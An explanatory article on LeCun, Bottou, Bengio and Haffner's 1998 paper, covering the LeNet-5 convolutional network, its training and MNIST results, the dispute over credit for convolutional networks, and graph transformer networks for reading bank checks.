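# LeNet-5 and the 1998 Paper "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition"

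## Handwriting recognition at Bell Labs before 1998

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* explains how computers can learn to read handwriting and print. Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner published it in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, in November 1998. It brings together about ten years of work at AT&T Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, and at its successor AT&T Labs. The paper describes LeNet-5, a neural network that recognises single characters; graph transformer networks, a method for training all the stages of a reading system together; and a commercial bank check reader built from both.

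"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" mainly argues that recognition systems improve by "relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed heuristics", the rules of thumb that programmers write down. The paper still maintains that every learning method needs some prior human knowledge of the task, and that the network's connections are a good place to put it. For example, a designer who knows that a 7 is still a 7 after it moves two pixels to the left can build that fact into the connections and let the network learn the rest from the training data.

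### The design the authors argued against

Recognition systems of the time usually had two modules. A feature extractor reduced the raw image to a short list of measurements, and a classifier used them to assign the image to a category. For digits, the measurements might include the number of closed loops (two in an 8, one in a 6, none in a 7), the direction of strokes and the points where lines cross. Engineers mostly wrote the extractor by hand, and only the classifier learned from examples.

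Useful features stay the same when slant or size changes but differ from one digit to another. They are hard to find. Many people leave the top of an 8 open or close the top of a 4, so counting loops can mislead the classifier. The designer has to add further measurements, and LeCun and colleagues pointed out that the system's accuracy depends largely on how well the designer chooses them. Little of this work carries over to other tasks. A team that moved from digits to speech had to design new features, because loops and crossings mean nothing in a speech recording.

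Researchers worked this way because older learning methods succeeded only when the classifier received few numbers and the categories were easy to separate. Even an image of 16 by 16 pixels contains 256 numbers. According to LeCun and colleagues, these limits eased because of cheap computers with fast arithmetic, large collections of real examples, and learning methods that could handle inputs of many dimensions.

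In 1988, John Denker and colleagues at Bell Labs published a digit-reading program that rescaled and straightened each digit, thinned its strokes to a skeleton and ran eighteen hand-designed detectors over the result. Only the last stage learned from examples. The historian Harry Law, in *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996* (2023), gives the program's error rate as 6%.

### Learning by gradient descent

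A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve that keeps the result within fixed limits. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a digit reader, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels, and the last produces ten numbers, one for each digit. The weights determine what the network computes, so training means finding good values for them.

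Training needs a measure of failure. A loss function compares the network's output for an example with the correct answer and gives a number that grows as the two move apart. Gradient descent then requires, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, and the procedure moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

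A single unit with no activation function, a weight of 0.5 and an input of 2 outputs 1. If the correct answer is 2 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is also 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is twice the error (1 − 2 = −1) times the input, or −4. With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.7, the output rises to 1.4, and the loss falls to 0.36.

In a network of several layers, an early weight affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation finds the slope of the loss with respect to such a weight by applying the chain rule from the output backwards. Suppose the input of 2 came from an earlier unit with a weight of 2 and an input of 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the final output is −2. Multiplying by the later weight, 0.5, gives −1 for the earlier unit's output, and multiplying that by the unit's input, 1, gives −1 for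 the earlier weight. That weight therefore moves from 2 to 2.05. If both weights change at once, the output becomes 1.435 and the loss drops to about 0.32. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights.

The method works only if the loss changes smoothly. A count of mistakes is unsuitable because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged. LeCun and colleagues also recommended updating the weights after each example instead of averaging over the whole collection first. Each update is noisier, but thousands of handwritten 1s are so similar that going through them all before every update wastes time.

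Researchers have used gradient methods since the late 1950s, at first mostly for linear systems. Some had warned that a network of several layers would get stuck in a local minimum, a setting that every small change makes worse although better settings exist elsewhere. This was not a serious problem in practice, for reasons that the 1998 paper still called "somewhat of a theoretical mystery". David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation in the mid-1980s, but the *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, traces the general method to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and its proposed use in neural networks to Paul Werbos in 1982.

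A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a network with enough weights can memorise them. Researchers therefore keep back a separate test set. For the gap between the two error rates, LeCun and colleagues gave an approximate rule:

test error − training error ≈ k (h / P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h is the capacity of the network (roughly, the variety of patterns it could fit), k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the gap, and so does cutting the capacity to a quarter. But cutting capacity too far raises the training error, so the task was to find a network with few free weights that could still tell the digits apart.

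### From the Neocognitron to LeNet-4

In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima had already described a layered network that needed fewer weights, the Neocognitron. He modelled it on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had distinguished two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. "Simple" cells respond to a line in a particular place, while "complex" cells still respond if the line shifts. Fukushima alternated two corresponding kinds of layer. The first applies one small detector, with the same weights, at every position of the image, producing a grid of outputs (a feature map) that records where the feature occurs. The second averages neighbouring outputs, which is called subsampling, so that a slight shift of a stroke has little effect. As the layers alternate, later detectors respond to combinations of strokes over larger and larger areas of the image.

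LeNet-5 has the same basic structure as Fukushima's network but is trained differently. Fukushima fixed the weights in advance or set them by local unsupervised rules (Schmidhuber, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, 2014). Under these rules, the unit that responds most strongly to a pattern has its weights moved towards that pattern. The rules don't use the correct answer, so they don't steer the detectors towards the features that separate a 3 from an 8. LeNet-5 is trained with backpropagation, which does steer them because it carries the error at the output back to every detector.

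In 1987, Alex Waibel introduced time-delay neural networks for speech recognition, which combined shared weights with backpropagation. These networks apply the same weights at successive moments of a recording, so they can recognize a sound whether it comes early or late. Applying the same idea to images requires sharing weights across two dimensions.

LeCun joined Bell Labs in October 1988, in a department that AT&T had founded in 1984. In 1989 he and six colleagues published *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. They used 9,298 digits from zip codes on envelopes handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York, training on 7,291 and testing on the other 2,007. Each digit was a grey image of 16 by 16 pixels. A single network classified the size-adjusted images directly, using learned detectors in place of the eighteen that Denker's team had designed. Because detectors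 shared their weights across positions, the network's 64,660 connections had only 9,760 independent parameters. Training took three days on a Sun workstation.

The network misread 5% of the test digits, or about a hundred. Two people at the lab who read digits from the same source had an average error rate of 2.5%. The 1988 system's error rate was 6%, but the improvement is weak evidence for learned features because one percentage point is only about twenty digits in a test this size, and the two systems differed in more than one respect. Learned features more clearly saved labour, since nobody had to design the detectors. In *Deep Neural Nets*, a blog post written 33 years later, Karpathy described the system as the earliest real-world use of a network trained end to end by backpropagation that he knew of.

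Better evidence for building knowledge into a network's architecture came from a smaller experiment that LeCun reported in 1989. It used 480 images made from digits drawn with a computer mouse, 320 for training and 160 for testing. Five networks learned the training images perfectly. On the test images, a network with no hidden layer got 80% right and one with an ordinary hidden layer got 87%. A network with two layers of shared detectors reached 98.4%, with a third as many free parameters as the one that scored 87%. The test set was tiny, but since the networks did equally well in training, the difference is hard to explain by anything except their architecture. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) drew from this experiment the general rule that a network should have as few free parameters as possible without unduly reducing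 what it can compute.

They applied the rule in the network now known as LeNet-1, which had separate subsampling layers and only 2,578 free parameters. On postal digits it made 1% errors when allowed to reject about 9% of them. This trade-off is sensible for a post office, because a clerk can quickly read a rejected digit, while a misread one may send a letter to another town. However, longer codes are more likely to contain a rejected digit. If rejections were independent, only about 62% of five-digit zip codes would have none. Someone who writes one sloppy digit tends to write others, so the real share was probably higher.

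Law records an error rate of 3.4% for an updated version of the network in 1990. LeNet-4 followed in 1994, with about 17,000 free parameters, compared with about 60,000 in LeNet-5. The group had enlarged the network to suit MNIST, a new and much bigger collection of digit images, and LeNet-4 made fewer errors on it than LeNet-1.

### The language of the brain

The name "neural network" invites comparison with the brain, and Law's study traces how the Bell Labs group and the press used that comparison. In 1987 members of the group wrote of building machines with "some of the features of natural computers", and a conference paper described the brain as an "organic computer". The 1989 zip-code paper likened some of the learned detectors to those in biological vision. LeCun, Denker and Sara Solla found that removing surplus weights could improve a network, and they named the technique "optimal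 brain damage".

Law argues that such language credited the machine with work that people did. Postal staff collected and sorted the envelopes. Ching-Huei Wang and Sargur Srihari, contractors at the State University of New York, developed the method for segmenting the zip codes into single digits. The zip-code authors described the preparation of the images as minimal, but acknowledged that segmentation was a "very difficult problem". Clerks also handled what the machine could not read. In 1993 the Bell Labs researcher Craig Nohl put that share at a quarter of handwritten zip codes.

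Law's account of this labour is convincing, but the claim that talk of brains concealed it has weaker support, because some of the boldest phrases came from journalists. A writer for *R & D Magazine* declared in 1991 that neural networks "think like you and me". Nohl told a newspaper plainly that people sorted the rest, and Denker, who used the brain metaphor freely, publicly criticised promoters who presented neural networks as general problem solvers.

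### The dispute over credit

The usual account, as in Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, is that LeCun developed the convolutional network at Bell Labs. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* credits Fukushima with the architecture and Waibel with combining it with backpropagation, leaving "improvements" to LeCun's team. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), which announced Schmidhuber's appointment as the company's chief scientific adviser, also calls Fukushima the "original architect". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *the false glorification of yann lecun*, adds that Wei Zhang and colleagues trained such a network by backpropagation in 1988, in a paper in Japanese, and complains that LeCun rarely mentions predecessors. But the 1998 paper credits the Neocognitron and cites the work on time-delay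 networks. Schmidhuber's own *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) listed LeCun and colleagues under 1989 for applying backpropagation to Fukushima's layers. Responding to Schmidhuber's credit claims in general, LeCun said that a general idea is not enough and one must "contribute something concrete and operationalise this idea", as Analytics India Magazine reported. The critics have the better case on the dates, while the Bell Labs group's claim rests on making such networks read real mail, and later checks.

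## LeNet-5: structure, training and digit results

LeNet-5 takes a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image of one character and outputs a penalty for each character it can recognise. The penalty measures how badly the image fits that character, so the answer is the character with the lowest penalty.

### From the image to 84 numbers

The first layer, C1, is convolutional. It has six detectors, each a grid of 5 by 5 weights. At every position in the image, a detector takes the weighted sum of the 25 pixels beneath it, adds a constant b (the bias) and applies the S-shaped curve f:

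output(r, c) = f(b + Σ w(u, v) × pixel(r + u, c + v)), with u and v running from 0 to 4

A detector with positive weights in its middle column and negative weights on either side would respond to thin vertical strokes. A grid five pixels wide fits across a 32-pixel row in 28 positions, so each detector produces a 28 by 28 feature map. All 784 positions in a map share the same 25 weights and bias, which gives C1 only 6 × 26 = 156 parameters. With separate weights at each position, it would need 122,304. Because the weights are shared, the network also doesn't have to relearn the same stroke for each place it might appear.

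| Layer | Input to each unit | Output | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 5 × 5 patch of the image | 6 maps of 28 × 28 | 156 |
| S2 | 2 × 2 block of one C1 map | 6 maps of 14 × 14 | 12 |
| C3 | 5 × 5 patches of 3, 4 or 6 S2 maps | 16 maps of 10 × 10 | 1,516 |
| S4 | 2 × 2 block of one C3 map | 16 maps of 5 × 5 | 32 |
| C5 | 5 × 5 patches of all 16 S4 maps | 120 single values | 48,120 |
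| F6 | all 120 values | 84 values | 10,164 |
| Output | all 84 values | 10 penalties for digits | none while its codes stay fixed |

The parameters add up to exactly 60,000, and four fifths of them are in C5.

S2 is a subsampling layer. Each unit averages a block of four neighbouring values, multiplies the average by a trainable coefficient, adds a bias and applies the S-shaped curve. The blocks do not overlap, so each map has half the height and width of the one before it. If a digit moves four pixels to the right, its features therefore move four places in C1, two in S2 and one in S4.

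C3 combines features. A unit there might respond to a horizontal stroke above a diagonal one, as in a 7. Most of its 16 maps draw on only some of the six maps in S2:

- six maps with 3 inputs: 6 × (3 × 25 + 1) = 456 parameters
- nine maps with 4 inputs: 9 × (4 × 25 + 1) = 909 parameters
- one map with all 6 inputs: 6 × 25 + 1 = 151 parameters

LeCun and colleagues gave two reasons for this arrangement. It limits the number of connections, and it breaks the symmetry between the maps: detectors with different inputs have to learn different features. Connecting everything would have taken 2,416 parameters instead of 1,516, a trivial increase in a network of 60,000, but it would have added 90,000 connections to compute for every image. The authors considered the second reason more important, though they reported no test of a fully connected C3. (The paper prints 156,000 connections for this layer.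 Since 1,516 parameters at 100 positions make 151,600, the figure seems to be a slip, which also inflates the published total of 345,308.)

C5 applies 120 detectors to 5 by 5 patches, and because the S4 maps are also 5 by 5, each detector fits in only one position. The designers still treated C5 as convolutional because a wider image would give each detector more positions, which lets the network scan a whole line of text. F6 then reduces the 120 values to 84.

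### The output layer and its pictures

The number 84 comes from a grid of 7 by 12 cells. For each character the designers drew a stylised picture on this grid, with +1 for ink and −1 for background. The output layer compares the values from F6, x, with the picture of each character i, w, by adding up the squared differences:

penalty y_i = Σ (x_j − w_ij)², with j running from 1 to 84

If the values from F6 exactly matched the picture of a 3, the penalty for 3 would be zero. If the picture of an 8 differed from the picture of a 3 in ten cells, the penalty for 8 would be 10 × 2² = 40.

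The more common design gives each class one output unit, which should be on for that class and off for all others. According to LeCun and colleagues, this works badly with more than a few dozen classes, because S-shaped units are hard to keep off most of the time. They wanted LeNet-5 to read all 95 printable characters. When the codes are pictures of the characters, a capital O, a small o and a zero get similar penalties if the image is ambiguous, and a later stage can use context to choose among them. The distances from these pictures also help to reject blots and badly cut characters, which tend to lie far from all of them.

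None of this matters much for isolated digits, as LeCun et al. (1998) acknowledged. The version of LeNet-5 in the group's software, documented in Lush's *lenet5*, has ordinary sigmoid output units. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, trained a variant without the distance layer and found no loss of accuracy.

### Two losses

The simplest loss is the average penalty of the correct character over the P training images:

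loss = (1 / P) × Σ y_correct

This works while the pictures stay fixed. If training can also adjust them, F6 can produce the same 84 values for every image, and all ten pictures can move to those values. Every penalty is then zero, and so is the loss, but the network can no longer tell a 1 from an 8. Even with fixed pictures, this loss does not directly raise the penalties of wrong answers.

LeCun and colleagues therefore gave a second loss, in which the characters compete. For one image it is:

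loss = y_correct + log(e^(−j) + Σ e^(−y_i)), with i running over all the characters

The first term pushes the correct penalty down, and the second pushes all the penalties up, including the wrong ones. If the constant j is 1, the collapsed network, with all ten penalties at zero, has a loss of log(0.37 + 10), or about 2.34. If the correct penalty is zero and the other nine are 40, the loss is log(0.37 + 1), or about 0.31, so collapse no longer gives the lowest loss. The constant stands for a "rubbish" class of images that show no character, and it also keeps training from further raising penalties that are already large.

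### Training

Weight sharing requires a small change to backpropagation. The program computes the slope of the loss for each connection as if it had its own weight, then adds up the slopes for connections that share a weight.

Sharing also makes a single step size unsuitable. A weight in C1 acts at 784 positions, so a small change to it can alter the output a great deal, while a weight in F6 acts once. A step that suits the second may be far too large for the first. The standard remedy in numerical optimisation is to measure how sharply the loss curves in every direction, but for 60,000 weights a full table of curvatures would have 3.6 billion entries. LeCun and colleagues estimated only the curvature along each weight's own axis, h, and set:

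step size for a weight = ε / (0.02 + h)

They set ε at 0.0005 for the first two passes through the data and lowered it in stages to 0.00001. At the start, a weight with a curvature of 5 would have a step size of about 0.0001, and one with almost no curvature about 0.025. The 0.02 keeps steps from becoming very large where the loss is nearly flat. The program updated the weights after every image but estimated the curvatures again only before each pass, using just 500 images, so the estimates added negligible computation.

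Twenty passes through 60,000 images took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor of a Silicon Graphics server. According to the 1998 paper, its method of setting step sizes converged reliably without much manual adjustment but didn't make training much faster. A modern reimplementation, mlhub's *LeNet-5 CNN*, keeps the distance layer and the competitive loss but uses plain gradient descent with one step size. Its best test error in 50 passes was 2.34%, more than twice the 1998 figure. That fits the idea that the step sizes mattered, but it is one run with one setting, and other details may differ.

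### The MNIST digits

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a United States government agency, had released two collections of handwritten digits, a training set written by Census Bureau employees and a test set written by high-school students. The employees' digits were much cleaner. Programs with error rates under 1% on the employees' digits had error rates around 10% on the students', so a poor test result might reflect the change of writers more than any weakness in the method.

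Corinna Cortes, Christopher Burges and LeCun mixed the students' digits with the employees'. They put the digits of 250 students in a new training set and those of the other 250 in a new test set, so that no student appears in both, then filled each set up to 60,000 with employees' digits. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass at the middle of a 28 by 28 image, which LeNet-5 receives with a blank border. The experiments used only 10,000 of the test images, half from students and half from employees. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommended the collection to people who wanted to try methods on real data with little preparation.

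### Results

LeNet-5's test error settled at 0.95% after about ten passes through the training set. Training with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 images showed that more data would probably help, so the researchers randomly shifted, stretched, squeezed and slanted the training digits to produce 540,000 new ones. The error fell to 0.8%, or 82 mistakes, although training was no longer than before and used each image only twice. Some of the 82 digits are ambiguous, but people can easily read several of the others, which are in styles that were rare in the training set.

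LeCun and colleagues compared these results with those of many other methods on the same test digits:

| Method | Error on the regular images | Error with altered images or method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12% | 8.4%, slant removed |
| Nearest neighbour | 5.0% | 2.4%, slant removed |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer of 300 | 4.7% | 1.6%, slant removed |
| Fully connected, hidden layers of 1,000 and 150 | 2.95% | 2.45%, distorted images added |
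| LeNet-1 | – | 1.7%, images reduced to 16 × 16 |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% or 1.1% | 0.8%, modified "virtual" method |
| Tangent distance | – | 1.1%, images reduced to 16 × 16 |
| LeNet-4 | 1.1% | 0.7%, three boosted networks, distorted images added |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | 0.8%, distorted images added |

A linear classifier gives each pixel a fixed weight for or against each digit. Nearest neighbour finds the most similar training images, and tangent distance is a version that ignores small shifts, rotations and changes of stroke thickness. Boosting trains a second network on a set of images, half of which the first network misclassified, and a third on images where the first two disagree. It then adds the three outputs. On average this took only 1.75 times as much computation as a single network, because the program skipped the other two when the first network's output had high confidence.

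### Did convolutional networks outperform everything else?

"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" states in its abstract that convolutional networks "outperform all other techniques". The clearest support is the comparison with fully connected networks. The larger one in the table has about 937,000 parameters, over fifteen times as many as LeNet-5, and made three times as many errors on the same images. But removing the slant from the images cut the error of a network with one hidden layer from 4.7% to 1.6%, slightly below LeNet-1's. One hand-designed step that took little computation could therefore achieve much of what the convolutional design achieved by learning.

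The claim is weakest against support vector machines. These find the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, store the training images that determine it (the support vectors), and compare each new image with them. Bernhard Schölkopf reached an error rate of 0.8% with a modified version, the same as LeNet-5. LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty of the error rates at about 0.1 percentage points, or ten digits in 10,000, so even the boosted networks' 0.7% is not clearly better. Readers could compare two classifiers more precisely by counting the digits that only one of them gets wrong, but the 1998 paper prints only LeNet-5's mistakes.

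LeCun and colleagues found the accuracy of support vector machines remarkable because the method has no built-in knowledge of images and would do just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way. That is true of the plain version, which had an error rate of 1.4% or 1.1%, but not of the virtual version, which tied with LeNet-5. *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines* (Burges and Schölkopf, 1996) explains that the virtual method improves accuracy by using changes known to leave the class the same. It adds altered copies of the support vectors, such as slightly shifted digits, and trains again. This lowered the error in that paper from 1.4% to 1.0%. The methods at the top of the table therefore all used some knowledge of how digits vary, whether in their connections, their measure of distance or their training images.

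The methods differed more clearly in computation and memory. A plain support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read one digit and the virtual version about twice that, against roughly 400,000 for LeNet-5. Burges and Schölkopf cut the number of operations to 650,000, with an error of 1.1%, by replacing the support vectors with a much smaller set. Nearest neighbour had to store all the training images, which took about 24 megabytes, while LeNet-5's weights fit in about 60 kilobytes.

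LeCun and colleagues also argued that MNIST understates the value of convolution, since its digits are already centred and scaled. On a real check, a program has to separate the characters, and the results have stray marks and uneven sizes. They estimated that LeNet-5 could cope with characters up to twice the usual size, shifted vertically by half their height or rotated by 30 degrees. The argument is plausible, but they supported it with examples and did not test the rival methods in the same way.

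Two decades later, Yadav and Bottou made a fairer comparison by retraining several of the old methods without distortions or slant removal. Their LeNet-5 variant had an error of 0.82%, against 1.47% for a support vector machine, 1.61% for a network with one hidden layer and 2.95% for nearest neighbour. The last two errors are far lower than the 1998 figures for regular images, so the original comparison exaggerated LeNet-5's lead over those methods. The LeNet-5 variant still had the lowest error, by a margin well beyond chance. The abstract's claim therefore holds for the plain methods, but the best support vector machine of 1998 matched LeNet-5 by using extra knowledge and far more computation.

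### The lost test digits

Bottou, an author of the 1998 paper, and Yadav had set out to recover the 50,000 test digits that the 1998 experiments left out and nobody had kept. By then hundreds of publications had reported results on the other 10,000, and many researchers suspected that methods had become tuned to those images.

The original NIST scans still existed, but the exact procedure for turning them into MNIST had been lost. Yadav and Bottou wrote a first version from the published description and some old code, matched its output to the known training digits, and used the worst matches to correct it. They found that a rounding mistake had left the digits half a pixel off centre. A network trained on properly centred digits does noticeably worse on the standard test. The 1998 paper also gives the wrong names for the two NIST collections and puts the number of digits written by students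 at 58,527 instead of 58,646.

The error of the LeNet-5 variant rose from 0.82% on the standard 10,000 test digits to 1.08% on the recovered ones. The error of the network with one hidden layer rose from 1.61% to 2.02%, and that of the best modern system tested rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. The order of the methods hardly changed. Yadav and Bottou concluded that overuse of the standard digits had made published error rates somewhat too low but had done little harm to comparisons, because all the methods are tested on the same digits. Overuse may not explain the whole rise. Nearest neighbour, which leaves little to tune, also did slightly worse on the recovered digits (3.19% against 2.95%), so the standard ones may be a little easier.

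### What later networks kept

In 1998 LeCun and colleagues predicted that the advantage of neural networks would grow as training collections got larger. The best-known confirmation came from AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 classes after training on more than a million images. It had 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, but training took only five to six days on two graphics processors. It won that year's ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points, and convolutional networks soon became the standard method in computer vision.

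AlexNet kept LeNet-5's central ideas: small detectors with shared weights, falling resolution, backpropagation through every layer and artificially altered training images. It changed most of the details. It takes the largest value in each block instead of the average, and replaces the S-shaped curve with a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. A softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, replaces the distance layer and its pictures. The usual loss for a softmax has the same form as LeNet-5's competitive loss without the rubbish class, so AlexNet kept that idea. Training used one step size for all weights, without curvature estimates, and added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. AlexNet also restricts some connections between maps, but only because the network was too big for the memory of one processor.

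MNIST remained a teaching example after it stopped being a serious benchmark. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that researchers widely consider it too easy and that people can read essentially all its digits, unlike those in the older postal collection. It is still convenient for quickly checking a new idea. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a study of networks that represent uncertainty about their weights, used it alongside Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures in the same format.

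## Graph transformer networks: training a whole reading system

LeNet-5 reads one character at a time, but handwritten characters can touch, overlap or break into separate strokes. A program has to separate the characters before LeNet-5 can read them, and often it must recognize them to know where to separate them. A vertical stroke after a 3 might be a 1 or the right-hand part of a badly joined 4. To decide, the program has to check whether the stroke and its neighbour together look like a 4.

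Engineers usually trained the recogniser on characters that people had cut out by hand, then connected it to a program that made its own, less reliable cuts. In AT&T's *Module for constructing trainable modular network*, a patent filed in March 1997, Bengio, Bottou and LeCun gave two reasons why this works badly. Engineers who train on hand-cut examples assume that every other module works perfectly, and a module's error rate is not the same as the error rate of the final answer. Adding bad cuts to the training data by hand is slow, and people label them inconsistently. LeCun and colleagues gave the example of the right half of a 4, which could be labelled as a 1 or as no character at all.

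Their answer was the graph transformer network (GTN), which is unrelated to the transformer networks of 2017 and later. Bottou, Bengio and Le Cun had outlined the design in a 1996 draft report, *Document Analysis with Transducers*. Each module takes in a graph of competing hypotheses and outputs another, so the system can wait until the last module to choose between hypotheses. Gradient descent can then adjust the modules together, using images labelled only with the correct text.

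### From cuts to readings

The segmentation program makes more cuts than it needs, to make it more likely that the right ones are among them. It might cut wherever a column contains little ink. Suppose it cuts a hastily written 34 into three pieces: most of the 3, a short stroke, and most of the 4. The segmentation graph has a node for the start, one for each of the two cuts and one for the end. An arc between two nodes holds the ink between them. There are five arcs, one for each piece and one for each pair of neighbouring pieces. They form three paths from start to end, each using all the ink exactly once. The stroke stands alone in one path, belongs to the 3 in another and belongs to the 4 in the third.

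The recogniser reads the image on each arc and replaces that arc with ten, one for each digit, with a penalty attached. The result is the interpretation graph. In this example it has 50 arcs and 1,200 paths, and the penalty of a path is the sum of the penalties on its arcs. Suppose only five arcs have penalties low enough to matter:

| Ink | Read as | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First piece and stroke | 3 | 0.7 |
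| First piece and stroke | 8 | 0.5 |
| Last piece | 4 | 0.5 |
| First piece | 3 | 0.8 |
| Stroke and last piece | 4 | 0.6 |

Two paths then read 34, with penalties of 1.2 and 1.4, and one reads 84, with a penalty of 1.0.

A longer line has far too many paths to list. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one by working through the nodes from left to right. It sets v to zero at the start and computes for every other node n:

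v(n) = min [v(source of arc) + penalty of arc], over all arcs into n

At the second cut, the lowest penalty is 0.5, from the 8. At the end, the program compares 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 with 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and keeps the lower total, 1.0. This total is the Viterbi penalty, and its path gives the wrong answer, 84.

The Viterbi penalty ignores the fact that two different ways of cutting the ink both give 34. The forward penalty counts them both. It replaces the minimum with a sum of exponentials:

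f(n) = −log Σ e^(−[f(source of arc) + penalty of arc]), over all arcs into n

For the two paths that read 34, the forward penalty is −log(e^(−1.2) + e^(−1.4)) = 0.60. The penalty for 84 is 1.0, so the correct reading now has the lowest penalty. If one path has a much lower penalty than the rest, the forward and Viterbi penalties are almost equal.

### Gradients through a minimum

Gradient descent can work through the Viterbi algorithm's seemingly all-or-nothing choice of the best path because the algorithm consists only of additions and minimums. The minimum of 1.2 and 1.4, for example, is 1.2. If the 1.2 rises slightly, the minimum rises by the same amount, but if the 1.4 rises slightly, the minimum stays the same. The slope of the minimum is therefore 1 for the smallest input and 0 for the others. It is undefined only at an exact tie, which LeCun and colleagues considered harmless.

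Gradients can therefore flow back from the final penalty to the arcs on the best path, and from there into the recogniser. The recogniser used the same weights for all five images, so the program adds up the gradients from the five runs, as it does for shared weights inside LeNet-5. Each image produces a different graph, so the program records its calculations on the way forward and retraces them on the way back.

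### Four ways to train

LeCun and colleagues described four losses. In the example they give these values:

| Loss | Value | Slope for 34 (1.2) | Slope for 34 (1.4) | Slope for 84 (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viterbi | 1.2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discriminative Viterbi | 0.2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Forward | 0.60 | +0.55 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Discriminative forward | 0.51 | +0.22 | +0.18 | −0.40 |

Viterbi training minimises the penalty of the best path that gives the correct reading. To find this path, the program first discards all paths with other readings, which leaves the constrained graph. Nobody has to mark the correct cuts. However, nothing raises the penalty of 84, so the system can collapse in the way described for LeNet-5.

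Discriminative Viterbi training subtracts the penalty of the best path overall, correct or not, from that of the best correct path. In the example, it lowers the penalty of the first path to 34 and raises that of 84. But learning stops as soon as a correct path has the lowest penalty. If the penalties reached 1.09 for 34 and 1.10 for 84, the loss would be zero, although a slightly different 3 could reverse the order. The second path to 34 still doesn't affect the loss.

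Forward training includes that second path by minimising the forward penalty of all the correct paths. But it has no term for wrong readings, so collapse is again a risk.

Discriminative forward training subtracts the forward penalty of the whole graph from that of the correct paths. The forward penalty of all three paths together is 0.09, so the loss is 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51. The system's probability for the correct reading is e^(−0.51), or 0.60 (it matches the forward penalty of 34 only by coincidence). The gradients of +0.22 and +0.18 lower the penalties of the two 34 paths, and the larger gradient goes to the path that already has the lower penalty. The gradient of −0.40 raises the penalty of 84, and its size is the probability that the system gives to that wrong reading.

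An arc that lies on several paths receives the sum of their slopes. The last piece, read as a 4, gets 0.22 − 0.40 = −0.18. Training raises its penalty even though 4 is correct, because the wrong reading contributes a larger slope than the right one. Unlike the discriminative Viterbi loss, this one still produces slopes when the correct reading is only narrowly ahead. With penalties of 1.09 and 1.4 for 34 and 1.10 for 84, the slope for 84 would be −0.36. The slopes fade only as the probability of the correct reading approaches 1, so training concentrates on images that the system misreads or nearly misreads.

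### Composition with a grammar

A handwritten d can look like a c followed by an l, so "dish" might be read as "clish". A dictionary can rule this out if it is also a graph, with one path for every word. Composition combines the dictionary with the graph of possible readings. In *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio explained it using two tokens, one at the start of each graph, which may move only together and along arcs with the same letter. Each joint move adds an arc to a new graph, and that arc's penalty is the sum of the penalties on the two original arcs. The tokens can reach the end by following "dish". If they follow "clish", they can pass through c, l and i because of words such as "click", but they get stuck at s.

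A grammar for amounts of money works in the same way. Training also selects the correct paths this way, using a "dictionary" that contains only the right answer. The grammar can have its own penalties, such as for rare words, and gradient descent can adjust those too. The full result for a large dictionary would be enormous, so the program builds only the parts that its search visits.

Composition came from work on weighted finite-state transducers, graphs whose arcs carry an input symbol, an output symbol and a weight. Fernando Pereira, Michael Riley and Richard Sproat had used chains of them for language processing in 1994. Speech researchers had already trained neural networks together with a graph-based model. LeCun and colleagues claimed to have a new, systematic way to train many graph-based layers, with arcs that could hold images and lists of numbers as well as symbols.

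### Why the scores become probabilities only at the end

Turning the recogniser's penalties into probabilities straight away, so that the probabilities of the ten digits for each piece of ink add up to 1, does not work, as Bottou and Le Cun explained in *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition* (2005). The recogniser would have to divide all the probability among the characters, so it could not express that a fragment is no character at all.

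Suppose the right half of a 4 gets a penalty of 6 as a 1 and 10 as every other digit. All ten penalties are high, which is good evidence against the cut. But converting them into probabilities gives the 1 a probability of 0.86, which corresponds to a penalty of only 0.15, so the bad cut looks almost perfect. This is the label-bias problem, which Bottou had described in a 1991 thesis. An extra class for rubbish helps, but it is hard to collect examples of everything that is not a character.

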